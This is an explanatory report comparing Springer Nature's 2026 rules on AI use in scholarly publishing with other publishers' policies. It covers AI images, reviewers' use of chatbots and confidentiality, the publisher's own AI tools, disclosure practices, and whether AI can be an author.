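| Image | Likely treatment | What the author should do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-drawn picture of a cell, used as decoration | Refused | Draw it or hire an illustrator |
| AI-made bar chart of the author's own data | Outside the image rule | Check it against the data and declare the AI use |
| Flow chart with AI-drawn figures of patients | Probably refused, because it contains images | Replace the figures with text boxes |
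| Microscope photograph that AI sharpened | Case-by-case review | Explain the change in the caption and keep the original |
| Microscope photograph that AI generated | Prohibited without the publisher's explicit approval | Use a real photograph |
| AI-generated faces in a study of how people detect fakes | Possible exception | Ask the editor before submission and label the faces |

Sharpening is the hardest case. Some programs bring out detail that the camera recorded, while others add detail that a typical image would show. The second kind generates new content even though the author began with a real photograph. If the paper's claim depends on the added detail, the picture is no longer good evidence for it.

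### Why images face a stricter rule than text

Springer Nature has given two reasons for its image rule, copyright and research integrity. The copyright problem is partly about who owns an AI-generated image. Macmillan Education told its authors in 2024 that nobody can copyright AI-generated content. Springer Nature was more cautious in its March 2026 guidance, calling the legal issues "broadly unresolved" and very dependent on the case. Ownership matters for subscription articles because authors keep the copyright and give Springer Nature an exclusive licence to publish, which they can't do for an image that nobody owns.

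An image may also infringe someone else's rights without the author knowing, for example if it closely resembles an artist's work that was in the training data. This matters because Macmillan Education's standard contract requires authors to guarantee that their contribution is original and infringes nobody's rights.

But copyright can't fully explain why the rule is stricter for images, because text raises much the same questions. Macmillan Education let its authors generate a reading passage with AI if they checked and acknowledged it, but banned AI-generated images from published material, even though it believed that neither could be copyrighted.

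Integrity explains the difference better. In many papers a photograph is itself the evidence. A biologist, for example, shows a stained cell because the stain is the result. A reader can compare a sentence with the data behind it, but may have nothing to compare with the photograph. *Nature*'s editors raised a similar concern about verification in 2023. This concern is much weaker for a decorative drawing that supports no claim, and there the ban depends mostly on copyright. If the law becomes clearer, Springer Nature could reasonably relax the rule for decorative images and keep it for images used as evidence.

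### Do the old exceptions still stand?

The three exceptions in the earlier journal policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, were the same as those in the book policy and are narrower than they may look.

The exception for contracted agencies covers only agencies under contract with Springer Nature, so authors can't use it by buying a picture from another agency. The exception for articles about AI is reviewed case by case. A paper on detecting fake portraits could show some if the journal agreed, but a paper on heart disease couldn't use an AI-drawn heart just because it mentioned an AI tool.

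The exception for tools built on traceable scientific data may matter most to scientists. It also required authors to respect ethics, copyright and the tool's terms of use. A program that uses a public database of measured structures to draw molecules might qualify. A general image generator trained on pictures from across the internet almost certainly wouldn't, because nobody could trace its picture of a molecule to a measurement.

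Authors who used an AI image under one of the exceptions had to label it as AI-generated "within the image field". This probably means inside the picture's borders, where the label would remain if someone copied the picture without its caption. It could also mean a field in the submission system, so authors would benefit from asking which is meant.

The exceptions probably still apply. In November, Springer Nature's guidance page referred to a "limited range of established exceptions", and "established" suggests the existing ones. The September press release doesn't announce any change to them. In March the guidance page summarised the exceptions and stated the labelling duty, but now it only links to further information.

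The new framework also conflicts with the exception for articles about AI. Creating photorealistic deepfakes is now on the red list, with no exemption for research, but the exception may allow a team to make fake faces to study how people detect them. Springer Nature is very unlikely to have meant to stop such research, and the exception should prevail because it deals with this situation specifically. Until Springer Nature confirms this, the team should get the editor's written agreement before submitting the paper.

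## What may peer reviewers and editors do with AI?

Reviewers handle other people's unpublished work, so their choice of AI tool matters as much as the task they use it for. In *AI use by peer reviewers*, Springer Nature used to ask them not to upload manuscripts to AI tools. It made no exception for a university's own protected system and didn't say whether pasting a single paragraph counted as uploading.

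Reviewers may now use "secure or institutionally-approved AI tools", but it is unclear how much of a manuscript they may enter into them. Springer Nature's *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers* says that "limited use of manuscript content may be acceptable", depending on the tool's privacy policies and settings.

"Limited" could refer to the amount of text or to the purpose. *Springer Nature journal policies* only bars reviewers from putting manuscript content into unsecured or public tools, which seems to let them upload a whole paper to a secure one. The guidance page is stricter. Reviewers can satisfy both by pasting in only the passage they are asking about.

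The "or" between "secure" and "institutionally-approved" also creates problems. A university may have approved a chatbot for writing lecture notes without considering confidential documents from outside. Reviewers who are retired or independent have no institution to approve a tool, so they must judge for themselves whether it is secure.

### Why confidentiality matters

If an unpublished result leaks, a rival group may publish it first, or the authors may lose the chance to patent an invention. Some manuscripts also contain personal data. A patient with a rare disease may have agreed to an anonymous description in a medical journal, but that consent is unlikely to cover a reviewer uploading the description to a chatbot.

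A chatbot's provider may keep what people type and use it to train later models. According to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on content from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, but doesn't train on content from business accounts by default. Even after a user opts out, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user rates an answer in it with a thumbs up or down. A reviewer who pastes in part of a manuscript and rates the answer could therefore allow OpenAI to train on the manuscript text. OpenAI didn't mention this in the March 2026 version of the page, so such terms are worth rereading from time to time.

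Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company keeps conversations with its chatbot Claude for five years if the user lets the company train AI on them, and still keeps them for 30 days if not. These terms cover the paid Pro and Max plans as well as the free one, so paying for a personal account doesn't make it a secure tool. The terms don't cover the versions for workplaces and education.

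These risks already matter in practice. UKSG's *How is AI used in peer review?* reports a survey of reviewers in which 13% of respondents said they used AI to digest or summarise an article under review.

### What to check before using a tool

Springer Nature tells reviewers to confirm the tool's data policies, follow their institution's guidance and approval, and use AI "proportionately and cautiously". They must also obey the law. Most reviewers aren't experts in software contracts, so it may help to turn this into a few questions:

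- Does the account belong to the institution, or is it a personal one?
- May the provider train on what the reviewer enters? Pedrotti told reviewers and editors in June to check this for every tool.
- How long does the provider keep the text, and can the reviewer delete it?
- Has the institution approved the tool for confidential documents, or only for general work?
- Does the passage contain personal data that the law or the patients' consent protects?

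If the reviewer can't find an answer, they shouldn't put the manuscript into the tool. The editor can say whether the journal would object, but probably won't know what a particular university has agreed with its supplier.

AI detectors need the same checks. A reviewer who suspects that an LLM wrote a manuscript may want to paste it into a detector, but the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory's *AI in Peer Review* warns that unsanctioned detectors may harvest the text. A university's licence isn't enough, because Springer Nature warns that even some enterprise and institutional versions keep uploaded text and train on it, which makes them unsuitable for unpublished manuscripts.

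AI detectors' terms vary. According to GPTZero's *Are you storing data from API calls?*, the company stores text entered on its website and uses it in aggregate to improve the service. By default it doesn't store text sent by an organisation's own software. Under Turnitin's *Data Usage Rights* (2025), the company may use submitted texts to train services containing its detector only if the customer has switched the detector on and doesn't use a private repository. The risk to a manuscript could therefore differ between two universities with the same product, and a reviewer may not know which settings apply. It is safer to describe the suspicion to the editor, who can ask the publisher to look into it.

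### Four requests, from help to delegation

Springer Nature makes reviewers responsible for independent evaluation, critical assessment of the manuscript, the recommendation to the editor and the content of the report. AI may support this work, but reviewers "must not delegate critique or judgement". Suppose someone reviewing the invented study of nurses' blood pressure has a secure chatbot from a university.

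Reviewers may use AI to translate their comments, which the framework lists as a green example. The reviewer has already done the thinking. But the reviewer should read the translation closely, because "the sample may be too small" could easily come back as "the sample is too small", which is a harsher criticism.

Asking a chatbot what a linear mixed model does raises little confidentiality concern, because the question contains nothing from the manuscript. Pasting in the results and asking what they mean shares part of the manuscript. Explaining the output of a statistical model is an amber example, so the reviewer may do it but has to check the explanation and disclose the use. It is unclear how much of the results section counts as limited use. A reviewer who needed a chatbot to understand the main analysis should tell the editor which parts someone else ought to judge.

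**"List the paper's weaknesses"** is the hardest request to classify. Springer Nature permits amber uses, in which "AI contributes to reasoning or critique", but forbids delegating critique, and this request could be either. If the reviewer writes a list first, asks the chatbot what is missing and checks each suggestion against the paper, AI is probably only supporting the critique. If the reviewer starts from the chatbot's list and trims it, AI has largely determined what the report covers. In a study of night-shift nurses, for example, the reviewer might then never notice that nurses who cope badly with night shifts may have left the job before the study began, a problem the manuscript might not mention.

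Springer Nature doesn't discuss the order of work, though it could easily add this. It also doesn't say whether a reviewer may upload the whole manuscript to get a list of weaknesses, which would usually be necessary for the list to be useful. Uploading the whole manuscript is hard to call limited use, even in a secure tool.

A reviewer who asks an LLM to "write the report" is delegating peer review, which is a red example. It remains red even if the reviewer reads and signs the report, because AI has supplied both the assessment and the recommendation. If the reviewer instead asks it to "turn my notes into a report", structuring the comments is green and extensive writing support is amber. However, an LLM given six short notes may add criticisms of its own. The reviewer should delete any point that wasn't in the notes, or treat it as a new suggestion and check it.

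Writing for Springer Nature's research integrity team in *Peer review in the age of AI*, Kersjes (2025) argued against delegating reviews to AI because people bring accountability, an understanding of context, ethical judgement and tact. Kersjes accepted that LLM reports had matched or beaten human ones on a few measures in a small study by the medical journal *The BMJ*. The argument that people write better reviews has since weakened further, as King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, rated AI reviews above those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Accountability is a better reason for the rule because, however good the models are, an editor who doubts a criticism needs to be able to ask the person who made it.

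### How reviewers disclose AI use

Springer Nature previously asked reviewers to declare AI use that had supported their evaluation of a manuscript's claims. A reviewer who used AI only to translate comments could reasonably have left it undeclared. In the August policy extract, Springer Nature lists disclosure among reviewers' duties without that limit, so reviewers now seem to have to disclose translation too. They could easily miss this, because the answer about reviewers on the guidance page doesn't mention disclosure.

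Pedrotti's slides contain a template in which reviewers and editors name the tool, its provider and their reason for using it, then accept full responsibility for the content. The template would still work under the new rules, although a reviewer who put manuscript text into a tool should add which text it was and how the tool protected it.

The slides also exempted AI features in specialist assistive technology for disabled people, if the user needed them solely for accessibility. Neither the August extract nor the guidance page repeats the exemption. Springer Nature should restore it explicitly. Otherwise, a blind reviewer might have to declare a screen reader and so reveal a disability to the editor.

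### What editors must do

Editors have to judge other people's use of AI as well as their own, and respond in proportion to the risk. An editor who learns that a reviewer used AI to polish some sentences without declaring it might send a short reminder. A much stronger response is needed when a report criticises an experiment that isn't in the paper, whether or not AI wrote the report.

Springer Nature doesn't say what editors should do when they intervene in an unclear case. The obvious first step is to ask the reviewer what the tool did and which judgements were the reviewer's own. If the answers are poor, the editor could set the report aside and invite another reviewer. Doing so delays the authors by several weeks, so an editor under pressure may prefer not to ask.

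Editors must report breaches of the AI rules to the publisher, which handles them under its existing integrity and ethics procedures. Putting a manuscript into a public chatbot would clearly be a breach by a reviewer, even if the resulting review was excellent.

Springer Nature says much less about editors' use of AI. The guidance page covers which tools reviewers may use but not which ones editors may use. Under the shared framework, asking a secure tool to summarise two conflicting reviews is probably amber, like other explanatory summaries, and asking it whether to accept the paper is red. The August extract lists disclosure as a duty of authors and reviewers but not of editors. Everyone must disclose amber uses, yet Springer Nature doesn't say whether an editor should tell the authors, the reviewers or only the publisher. Authors have the most at stake, and a line in the decision letter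 would be enough to tell them.

### The publisher's own AI tools

Springer Nature itself uses AI in editorial work on a large scale. In a March 2026 press release, *Springer Nature embraces AI tools across the publishing process* (2026), it said that over 1.5 million papers had "benefited from" nearly 60 AI tools in 2025. AI did not necessarily assess the science in all of them, because the tools also do other tasks, such as helping authors find a suitable journal.

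Many of the tools are in Snapp, the company's peer review platform. The platform had reached a million submissions by the end of 2023, according to the company's article *Snapp*. According to the March release, 90% of authors, 81% of reviewers and 70% of editors rated their experience with Snapp good or excellent.

The tools differ in how close they come to judging a paper:

| Tool | What it does | Use in 2025 |
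|---|---|---|
| Peer Reviewer Recommender | Suggests reviewers to editors | Over 400,000 recommendations |
| Journal Transfer Recommender | Suggests another journal for a manuscript | Over half a million recommendations |
| Editor Evaluation | Helps editors see whether a paper rests on sound science | Nearly half a million manuscripts |

In January 2025, Springer Nature also introduced a tool for editorial quality checks, announced in *Authors, editors and peer reviewers supported with launch of new AI tool* (2025). It runs 14 checks before review, on matters such as data availability statements, ethics, clinical trials and possible misuse of the research, and alerts editors to manuscripts they may want to hold back. The company tested it on more than 100 journals and said that a human expert double-checks the results before a final decision.

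Springer Nature and Google DeepMind are designing an AI assistant for peer reviewers. According to *Springer Nature and Google DeepMind collaborate to enhance the peer review experience*, it will help reviewers navigate a manuscript, analyse its text, charts and figures, and identify areas that may need closer attention. It was still a prototype in testing in October 2026.

### Does the publisher automate what it restricts?

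A reviewer might fairly complain that Springer Nature discourages uploading a manuscript to a chatbot while running its own AI on hundreds of thousands of manuscripts. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Now Is the Time for AI in Peer Review* (2026) makes the related point that publishers in general increasingly rely on AI to screen for integrity problems, while its use in peer review remains contested.

Confidentiality is a good reason for Springer Nature to offer reviewers its own AI tool before it trusts them to pick one. Authors have already given the publisher their manuscripts, and it says that its prototype assistant runs only on its private Gemini Enterprise platform and that all test content stays in its own secure environment. A reviewer who uses a personal chatbot sends the paper to a company that the authors never chose.

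Springer Nature says that people make the decisions where judgement is needed. Frank Vrancken Peeters, the chief executive, promised "clear human oversight and accountability" in the March release, and Reuss (2025), in *Harnessing AI to power research integrity*, wrote that an expert is "always involved at every step" of the quality checks. This is convincing for simple checks, because if the tool reports that a data availability statement is missing, an editor can look for it in a minute.

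It is less convincing for Editor Evaluation. Judging whether a paper's science is sound is a large part of a reviewer's job, and an editor can't verify the tool's assessment without reading the paper properly. Reuss promoted the quality-check tool as a way to remove unsound submissions "without much time or effort". But the framework requires human judgement to be demonstrable when AI contributes to an evaluation, and a glance at a warning would demonstrate little. A reviewer who skimmed an AI's list of weaknesses and agreed with it could also say that a person had made the decision.

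The new assistant will raise the same difficulty, since pointing a reviewer to some parts of a paper draws attention away from others. The company says in *AI approach & principles* that it documents key decisions about its AI systems and audits them where appropriate. It could support its reply by publishing how often editors overrule the tools, how long they spend on flagged papers, and how many flagged papers they later accept. If editors almost never disagreed with Editor Evaluation, that could mean either that the tool is very accurate or that editors have stopped checking it. Finding out which would require an independent check of a sample of its evaluations.

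## How do other publishers' rules differ?

Springer Nature is now stricter than several large publishers on language editing and illustrations, but looser on what reviewers may put into AI tools. Publishers mostly agree on AI authorship and disclosure. *Journal AI Policies in 2026* (2026) compares 50 policies and was published by Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks to authors. By its count, as of mid-November, 46 policies ruled out AI authors, none allowed them, and 45 required authors to disclose AI use.

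Manusights also counted 31 policies that bar reviewers from uploading manuscripts to an AI tool, and 8 that allow it only under conditions, such as using a secure tool. Springer Nature's new rule resembles those 8. Manusights' summaries of Elsevier's and PLOS's rules match the publishers' own pages. But its totals count a single journal's policy the same as a whole publisher's, so they don't show what share of reviewers work under a ban.

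### Four sets of rules

The table compares Springer Nature with Elsevier, the non-profit publisher PLOS and the American Chemical Society (ACS). Elsevier's rules come from its page *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in June 2026, and PLOS's come from its *Ethical Publishing Practice*. The ACS rules, updated on 6 November, come from Manusights' comparison and its *ACS Catalysis AI policy*.

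| Point | Springer Nature | Elsevier | PLOS | ACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language editing with AI | Authors should declare it | No declaration for basic spelling, grammar and punctuation checks; declaration for substantive changes to sentence structure or organisation | No disclosure needed, even for rephrasing | No disclosure for spelling, grammar and formatting checkers; disclosure for substantial changes to text |
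| Manuscripts in reviewers' AI tools | Limited content, in secure or approved tools | Not allowed, even in private tools | Not allowed | Only in tools ACS has authorised |
| AI images | Generally not allowed | Allowed for explanation, not for primary research images | Allowed if they don't misrepresent research results | Not allowed for research results or table-of-contents graphics; otherwise allowed with a caption statement |
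| Place of disclosure | Methods section and a declaration at the end | Methods section, a declaration before the references, and image captions | Methods section, acknowledgements or figure legend | Acknowledgements, with extensive use in the Methods section |

PLOS also revised its AI policy in 2026. According to PLOS's *Research integrity*, it combined its rules for authors, editors and reviewers, added answers to common questions and clarified what authors must disclose. On 2 December, Routledge (2026) presented the changes to *PLOS Medicine*'s authors and reviewers in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*.

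### Language editing

Springer Nature requires authors to declare when they use a chatbot to correct spelling, restructure sentences or translate text. Elsevier requires disclosure only for the restructuring and translation. PLOS doesn't require disclosure for any of the three, but it recommends disclosing translation because an editor who knows about it can make sense of odd terminology.

PLOS's policy is no better organized than Springer Nature's. It tells authors to disclose "any AI use to generate or revise content", but the exemption for language editing appears only further down, in the answers to common questions, so an author who misses it might disclose more than PLOS requires.

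Oxford University Press (OUP) issued new guidelines on 10 September, the same day as Springer Nature's announcement (Research Information, *Oxford updates AI disclosure guidelines for academic authors*, 2026). An OUP survey had found that most researchers were unsure what to disclose. OUP's authors must now be open about "any significant use of AI tools" (Heaton, *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, 2026). An author who has used AI to polish a paragraph can't tell from the word "significant" alone whether that counts.

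Springer Nature has also moved away from the advice of its trade association, the STM Association, which said in 2023 that authors need not disclose using automated tools to refine their language. The rules at Elsevier, PLOS and ACS are still fairly close to that advice. Elsevier's threshold seems the most useful of the three, because an author can usually tell whether a tool has fixed a comma or restructured a sentence.

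A journal may be stricter than its publisher. *Economic History Review*, which Wiley publishes, forbids authors to use generative AI to write a submission. Its September 2026 policy lets them use it to correct grammar and improve clarity, provided that the words "remain entirely your own" (Economic History Review, 2026). That condition is difficult to follow literally, since a tool can hardly make a sentence clearer without changing its words.

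The same journal permits generative AI for data collection, coding, data cleaning and statistical analysis, subject to the usual academic standards. Springer Nature has nearly the opposite priorities. It rates polishing prose green and recommending a statistical test amber. The difference may reflect the subject, since a historian's argument, unlike most results in chemistry, is often inseparable from its wording.

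### Why strict publishers bar reviewers from uploading

PLOS gives two reasons for limiting reviewers' use of AI. The first is confidentiality. An AI company may train on an uploaded manuscript, and parts of it may then appear in answers to other users, who could reuse the work before anyone has vetted it. The second is that PLOS chooses reviewers for their personal expertise and wants them to use it. This reason would apply even if the tool were perfectly secure, which is why PLOS also tells reviewers not to have AI summarise or evaluate a submission.

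Elsevier argues that uploading a manuscript to an AI tool, even a private one, means sharing unpublished research with a third party's system. It defines a private tool as one that doesn't share or learn from what users enter, and keeps it no longer than the service requires. Its other objections concern sensitive or proprietary information and the risk of false or biased output, and are much the same as the reasons Springer Nature gave for its own earlier restriction.

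The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* goes further. Its October 2026 policy bars referees and editors from sharing any part of a manuscript with AI, including the AI detector Pangram, and from using AI to formulate a report (BJPS, 2026). The journal wants to protect authors' confidentiality and anonymity. It also considers it less risky to be too restrictive than too permissive while philosophers have no consensus on AI. It regards philosophy as a discipline conducted "by persons, for persons", a reason that would still apply if AI improved.

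Most publishers give authors more freedom to use AI than reviewers. Renee Hoch, PLOS's head of publication ethics, described this as the current standard in *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review*. The difference seems fair, because authors who use an insecure tool mainly risk their own unpublished work, while reviewers risk someone else's.

Strict rules are still hard to apply when reviewers use AI to edit their reports. Elsevier lets reviewers use a private tool to improve the language of a report but forbids them to enter "any information from" a manuscript, and a useful report contains a lot of such information. PLOS addresses this by letting reviewers translate or copy-edit their comments only if the comments reveal nothing confidential about the submission. That is consistent, but few comments would qualify, since even "The control group in the second experiment is too small"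 reveals something about an unpublished study.

Wiley issued its guidelines in October 2025, citing a survey in which 73% of respondents called for publisher guidance (Price, 2025, *New Wiley Guidelines Give Researchers Clear Path Forward in Responsible AI Use*). According to Manusights, Wiley lets reviewers use AI to organise, polish or translate their own feedback and to ask general questions about methods, provided they never enter manuscript content. The Lancet group bars reviewers from uploading manuscripts to AI tools and from any use of AI to assist the scientific review. Cambridge University Press bars reviewers from sharing manuscript content with any AI tool unless the journal agrees, and treats a breach as misconduct.

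ACS lets reviewers put confidential material into AI tools it has authorised, but doesn't let them use generative AI to draft or revise their reports. A reviewer who wants help with English is therefore better off at Wiley, while one who wants help reading a difficult manuscript may be better off at ACS. Springer Nature allows some of both kinds of help. One clear advantage of ACS's approach over Springer Nature's is that the publisher decides which tools are safe, so reviewers don't have to interpret a software contract.

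These publishers also use AI on manuscripts. PLOS may upload unpublished content to web-based tools for its submission checks. Elsevier gives editors private AI tools inside its editorial systems but forbids them to upload manuscripts to tools outside those systems. The complaint that a publisher automates work it restricts others from automating therefore applies to them too. Like Springer Nature, they can reply that they have vetted the tools, but that doesn't answer PLOS's second objection if a tool starts to evaluate the science.

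### Why Frontiers takes a more permissive view

Frontiers released its guidance on 13 April 2026 (Library Learning Space, 2026), five months before Springer Nature's announcement. Frontiers mainly argues that most peer reviewers already use AI, so policy should reflect this use instead of restricting it. Elena Vicario, its director of research integrity, told Research Information that publishers should offer "roadmaps" and not "roadblocks".

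Frontiers doesn't allow everything. Before using AI, a researcher, editor or reviewer should pass a set of checkpoints:

- what effect the use could have, and who oversees it
- how the use is governed
- what material the person may enter
- how the person will verify the output

Frontiers advises anyone who can't meet these conditions to use AI only for low-impact tasks or not at all. It also supplies prompts, templates, audit logs and worked examples, which Springer Nature's amber level lacks.

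If most reviewers use AI, a ban will be hard to uphold, but common use doesn't make it safe to upload a manuscript. The checkpoint on permitted material answers the strict publishers better than the argument from common practice does, because it deals with confidentiality directly. Frontiers also has an interest in the outcome, since it develops AI tools for publishing and its chief executive, Kamila Markram, calls it "an AI-native organisation".

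The journal eLife is also permissive. Manusights reports that its reviewers and editors may use generative AI as long as they disclose it.

### Images

Elsevier bases its rules for AI images on the difference between conceptual diagrams and images that represent research evidence (Zhang, 2026, *Updated generative AI policies for journals*). Authors may use AI to make flow charts, timelines, schematic illustrations and diagrams of an experiment. They may also use it to plot data if the plot comes directly from the data by a method others can reproduce. They may not use it to create or alter primary research images, such as microscope photographs, patient scans or western blots, which show proteins separated in a gel. Even to adjust brightness and contrast in these images, they must use established image software.

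An Elsevier journal could therefore publish an AI-drawn picture of a cell that Springer Nature would probably refuse, with a note in the caption. A PLOS journal could too, since PLOS lets authors use AI-generated figures to illustrate a point or summarise results. According to Manusights, OUP allows AI images with disclosure, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* now allows limited use for illustrations. The Lancet group restricts AI images.

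Elsevier's policy weakens the copyright argument for Springer Nature's broader ban. Elsevier also publishes subscription journals and faces the same unsettled law, but it manages the risk with conditions. Authors must check that a tool's terms allow publication, and must not generate images that duplicate or refer to existing copyrighted images or real people. For graphical abstracts, which summarise a paper in one picture, Elsevier bars general-purpose image generators and recommends dedicated illustration programs such as BioRender, whose licences are clearer. Under these conditions, authors have to read licences themselves, and some will misread them. A ban avoids that problem but also rules out many harmless drawings.

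The small graphics in ACS's tables of contents have no captions, so ACS worries that authors would have nowhere to disclose that they used AI to make them.

### Where the disclosure goes

Manusights found that 32 of the 50 policies ask for disclosure in the Methods section, 19 in the acknowledgements and 11 in a separate AI declaration. Many name more than one place. The Lancet group, much like Springer Nature, asks for research uses to be disclosed in the Methods section and for a declaration at the end of the manuscript. OUP asks for disclosure in the Methods section or acknowledgements and also in the cover letter, which the editor sees early but readers never see.

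Even within Springer Nature, journals differ on where authors should describe AI use. Manusights noted that *BMC Medicine* and *Genome Biology* ask for this in the Methods section, while the page for the Nature titles doesn't specify a section. The *Science* journals, by contrast, share one policy from their publisher, the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

These differences cause the most trouble when a journal rejects a paper and its authors send it elsewhere. An author who moves from PLOS to Elsevier may have to declare some AI rewriting that PLOS never asked about, perhaps a year after doing it. Keeping a log from the start solves most of this problem. Besides the details Springer Nature asks for, the log should name the tool's maker, which the JAMA medical journals ask for. It should also record which parts of the paper the tool affected and how the author checked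 the output, both of which PLOS asks for.

Springer Nature wants authors to declare their prompts. Elsevier, more practically, asks them to keep the prompts, outputs and edited drafts themselves and provide them if an editor asks. The published statement needs to include only the tool, its purpose and the authors' acceptance of responsibility, and Elsevier supplies the wording. Elsevier also exempts assistive technology, which Springer Nature's current guidance does not.

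According to Manusights, the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister title *JCI Insight*, unlike Springer Nature, ask for a paragraph on AI use in every manuscript and provide a set statement for authors who used no AI.

### What the shared standards settle

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes recommendations for medical journals, and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises editors and publishers on ethics. Both hold that AI cannot be an author. *From policing authors to stewarding science* (Abulibdeh, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) examined the policies of both bodies and of 11 medical journals, and noted that journals often adopt the two bodies' guidance, sometimes word for word. This helps explain why publishers agree so closely on authorship.

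Publishers agree much less on disclosure. Abulibdeh and colleagues found wide support for it but no shared standard, with proposals ranging from a brief acknowledgement to a full report of versions and prompts. They chose the journals by their own judgement, so their sample can't show how common each rule is, but the spread in Manusights' counts also suggests that there is no shared standard. For medical research, they point to a consensus guideline called GAMER, which covers the tool and its role, the prompts, data privacy and how authors checked the content.

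The STM Association's September 2025 classification offers publishers a shared vocabulary for describing the use of AI in preparing manuscripts. It divides these uses into nine classes, but is explicitly not meant to harmonise publishers' policies. Staff from Springer Nature, Elsevier, Wiley, ACS and other publishers helped to write it.

The table below matches the nine classes with Springer Nature's levels. The matches are inferred from Springer Nature's examples and tests, and several classes have no exact counterpart.

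| STM class | Likely level | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the language | Green | Amber if the editing is extensive |
| Writing or drafting text | Amber | Red if AI supplies conclusions that the authors present as their own |
| Translating the manuscript | Green | Red if no author can check the translation |
| Refining how data are presented | Green | Amber or red if the values change |
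| Making illustrative images | Generally barred by the separate image rule | An established exception |
| Visualising data or results | Green | Amber if AI also interprets the pattern |
| Tidying code in the paper | Green | Amber if the code works differently afterwards |
| Finding references | Amber | Red if the references are invented |
| Presenting AI output as original research data | Red | Nothing, because this is fabrication |

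STM classifies AI uses by activity, while Springer Nature classifies them by their effect on human judgement, so the two schemes only partly match. STM puts drafting a description of the laboratory equipment in the same class as drafting the paper's conclusion, although drafting the conclusion carries far more risk. STM also leaves out AI used in the research itself, so it has no class for most of Springer Nature's amber examples, such as suggesting an experiment or a statistical test.

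The schemes could still work together. An author could tick the STM classes on a submission form, which takes little judgement. The editor could then look more closely at the uses that might be amber or red.

An international project is drafting a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research. PLOS says it will follow the project and update its policy as needed, and Heaton presented OUP's new guidelines as support for researchers while that work continues. A common standard could spare authors from rewriting the same statement for each journal. Language editing may be the hardest part for publishers to agree on, since Springer Nature has just asked authors to declare it and PLOS still tells them they don't have to.

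## Can AI do the research, or be named as an author?

Publishers who disagree about illustrations and language editing still agree that AI cannot be an author, and they mostly rely on one argument:

1. An author must answer for the work.
2. An AI system cannot answer for anything it does.
3. Therefore an AI system cannot be an author.

Answering for a paper, in this sense, means being morally responsible for it. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) argue that current AI systems that plan and carry out research with little supervision aren't morally responsible for their work. They compare such a system to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. We don't blame the child, who caused the damage, but we might blame the parent, who should have been watching. Moral responsibility requires understanding a duty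 and being moved to act on it, and Resnik and colleagues see too little evidence that current AI can do either. They admit that some philosophers set a lower standard, and that future systems might meet the standard.

Another, more practical defence comes from a reader's reply to *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post in the mathematician Michael Harris's newsletter, Silicon Reckoner. Holding someone accountable is only worthwhile if it makes a difference to them, and it makes none to software. A journal can bar a dishonest author from submitting again, but an LLM has no career to lose. This defence is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness.

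The first step is weaker. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, accepts that AI cannot answer for a paper but points out that many human authors can't either. In a large medical trial, the statistician may not understand the drug and a doctor at one hospital may never have seen the analysis. Sometimes nobody understands the whole study well enough to vouch for it. Levy sees three ways out:

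- Drop accountability as a condition of authorship, in which case AI may already qualify.
- Apply the condition strictly, and move many human authors to some lesser category.
- Ask each author to answer only for their own contribution.

The third option changes current practice least, and it still excludes AI, which cannot answer even for its own contribution. Levy's criticism therefore applies more to how publishers word the rule than to the rule itself. *Springer Nature journal policies* uses the demanding wording, requiring authors to "remain fully accountable for originality, accuracy, and integrity", which few co-authors on a forty-person trial could honestly promise.

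In 2023 a group of journal editors conceded, in their *Editors’ statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies*, that the argument for allowing only human authors may seem to settle the question "by sheer stipulation". It accepts that AI might one day write as well as people but still reserves authorship for people. The objection is partly right, but there are reasons for the stipulation. Moruzzi (2026) argues in *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship* that the human-only rule in copyright law is a proxy for certain capacities, such as acting on intentions and controlling the result, rather than a judgment about species. If journals have the same kind of reason, they would have to reconsider their rule for an AI system that had those capacities.

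### Does the argument settle who gets the credit?

Readers use a byline to find out whom to ask when something looks wrong, and hiring committees use it to see who did the work. The accountability argument concerns only the first use, because contributing to a paper is different from being able to answer for it. Resnik and colleagues themselves advise scientists to supervise an AI agent as if it were a graduate student, and a student who did the same work would normally be an author.

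When AI does nearly everything, a paper can have no eligible author. Suppose an agent chooses the question, analyses the data and drafts the paper, and the scientist in charge reads it and changes a few sentences. The agent can't be an author because it can't answer for the paper, and the scientist contributed too little to qualify.

Resnik and colleagues would prevent this by requiring people to contribute more from the start. If it is too late for that, a person could audit the data, reproduce an experiment or propose another interpretation. They call this less than ideal. This work would probably make the paper more reliable, but it is a strange way to establish who made the discovery, since the person earns authorship by checking something AI already found.

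The mathematician Giovanni Mongardi went further, in a comment that theHigherGeometer (2026) shared online. Mongardi argued that if AI proves theorems, nobody can claim authorship of one, because prompting an LLM for a proof and writing it up looks just like buying a finished paper. One difference is that people who buy papers hide the seller, while someone who used an LLM can say so. Disclosure removes the deceit, but the person who wrote the prompt still didn't find the proof.

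### Two readings of the ban on AI-generated conclusions

A paper that openly says AI led the research could still break Springer Nature's rules on what AI may do, even if it doesn't list AI as an author. The company's documents are inconsistent on what those rules allow.

On the strict reading, AI may not generate a paper's conclusions even if the authors disclose it. *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance* lists "using AI to generate conclusions" as a use the company doesn't permit. The policy's core principle that AI "must not determine conclusions" has no exception for disclosed use either.

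On the permissive reading, AI may generate conclusions and reasoning as long as authors don't hide where they came from. The red examples mention hiding the source, which would be unnecessary if AI-generated conclusions were always forbidden. The amber level also lets AI contribute new ideas.

The permissive reading fits the policy's detailed wording better, and a policy normally outranks the press release that announces it. The two documents also conflict less than they seem to. The release gives AI-generated conclusions as an example of use that "would replace accountable human judgement", but a conclusion that AI proposed and a person then tested, and was willing to reject, needn't replace anyone's judgement. So AI is probably allowed to suggest a conclusion, but a person has to decide whether the evidence supports it.

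The table shows how each reading would treat work whose authors disclose everything.

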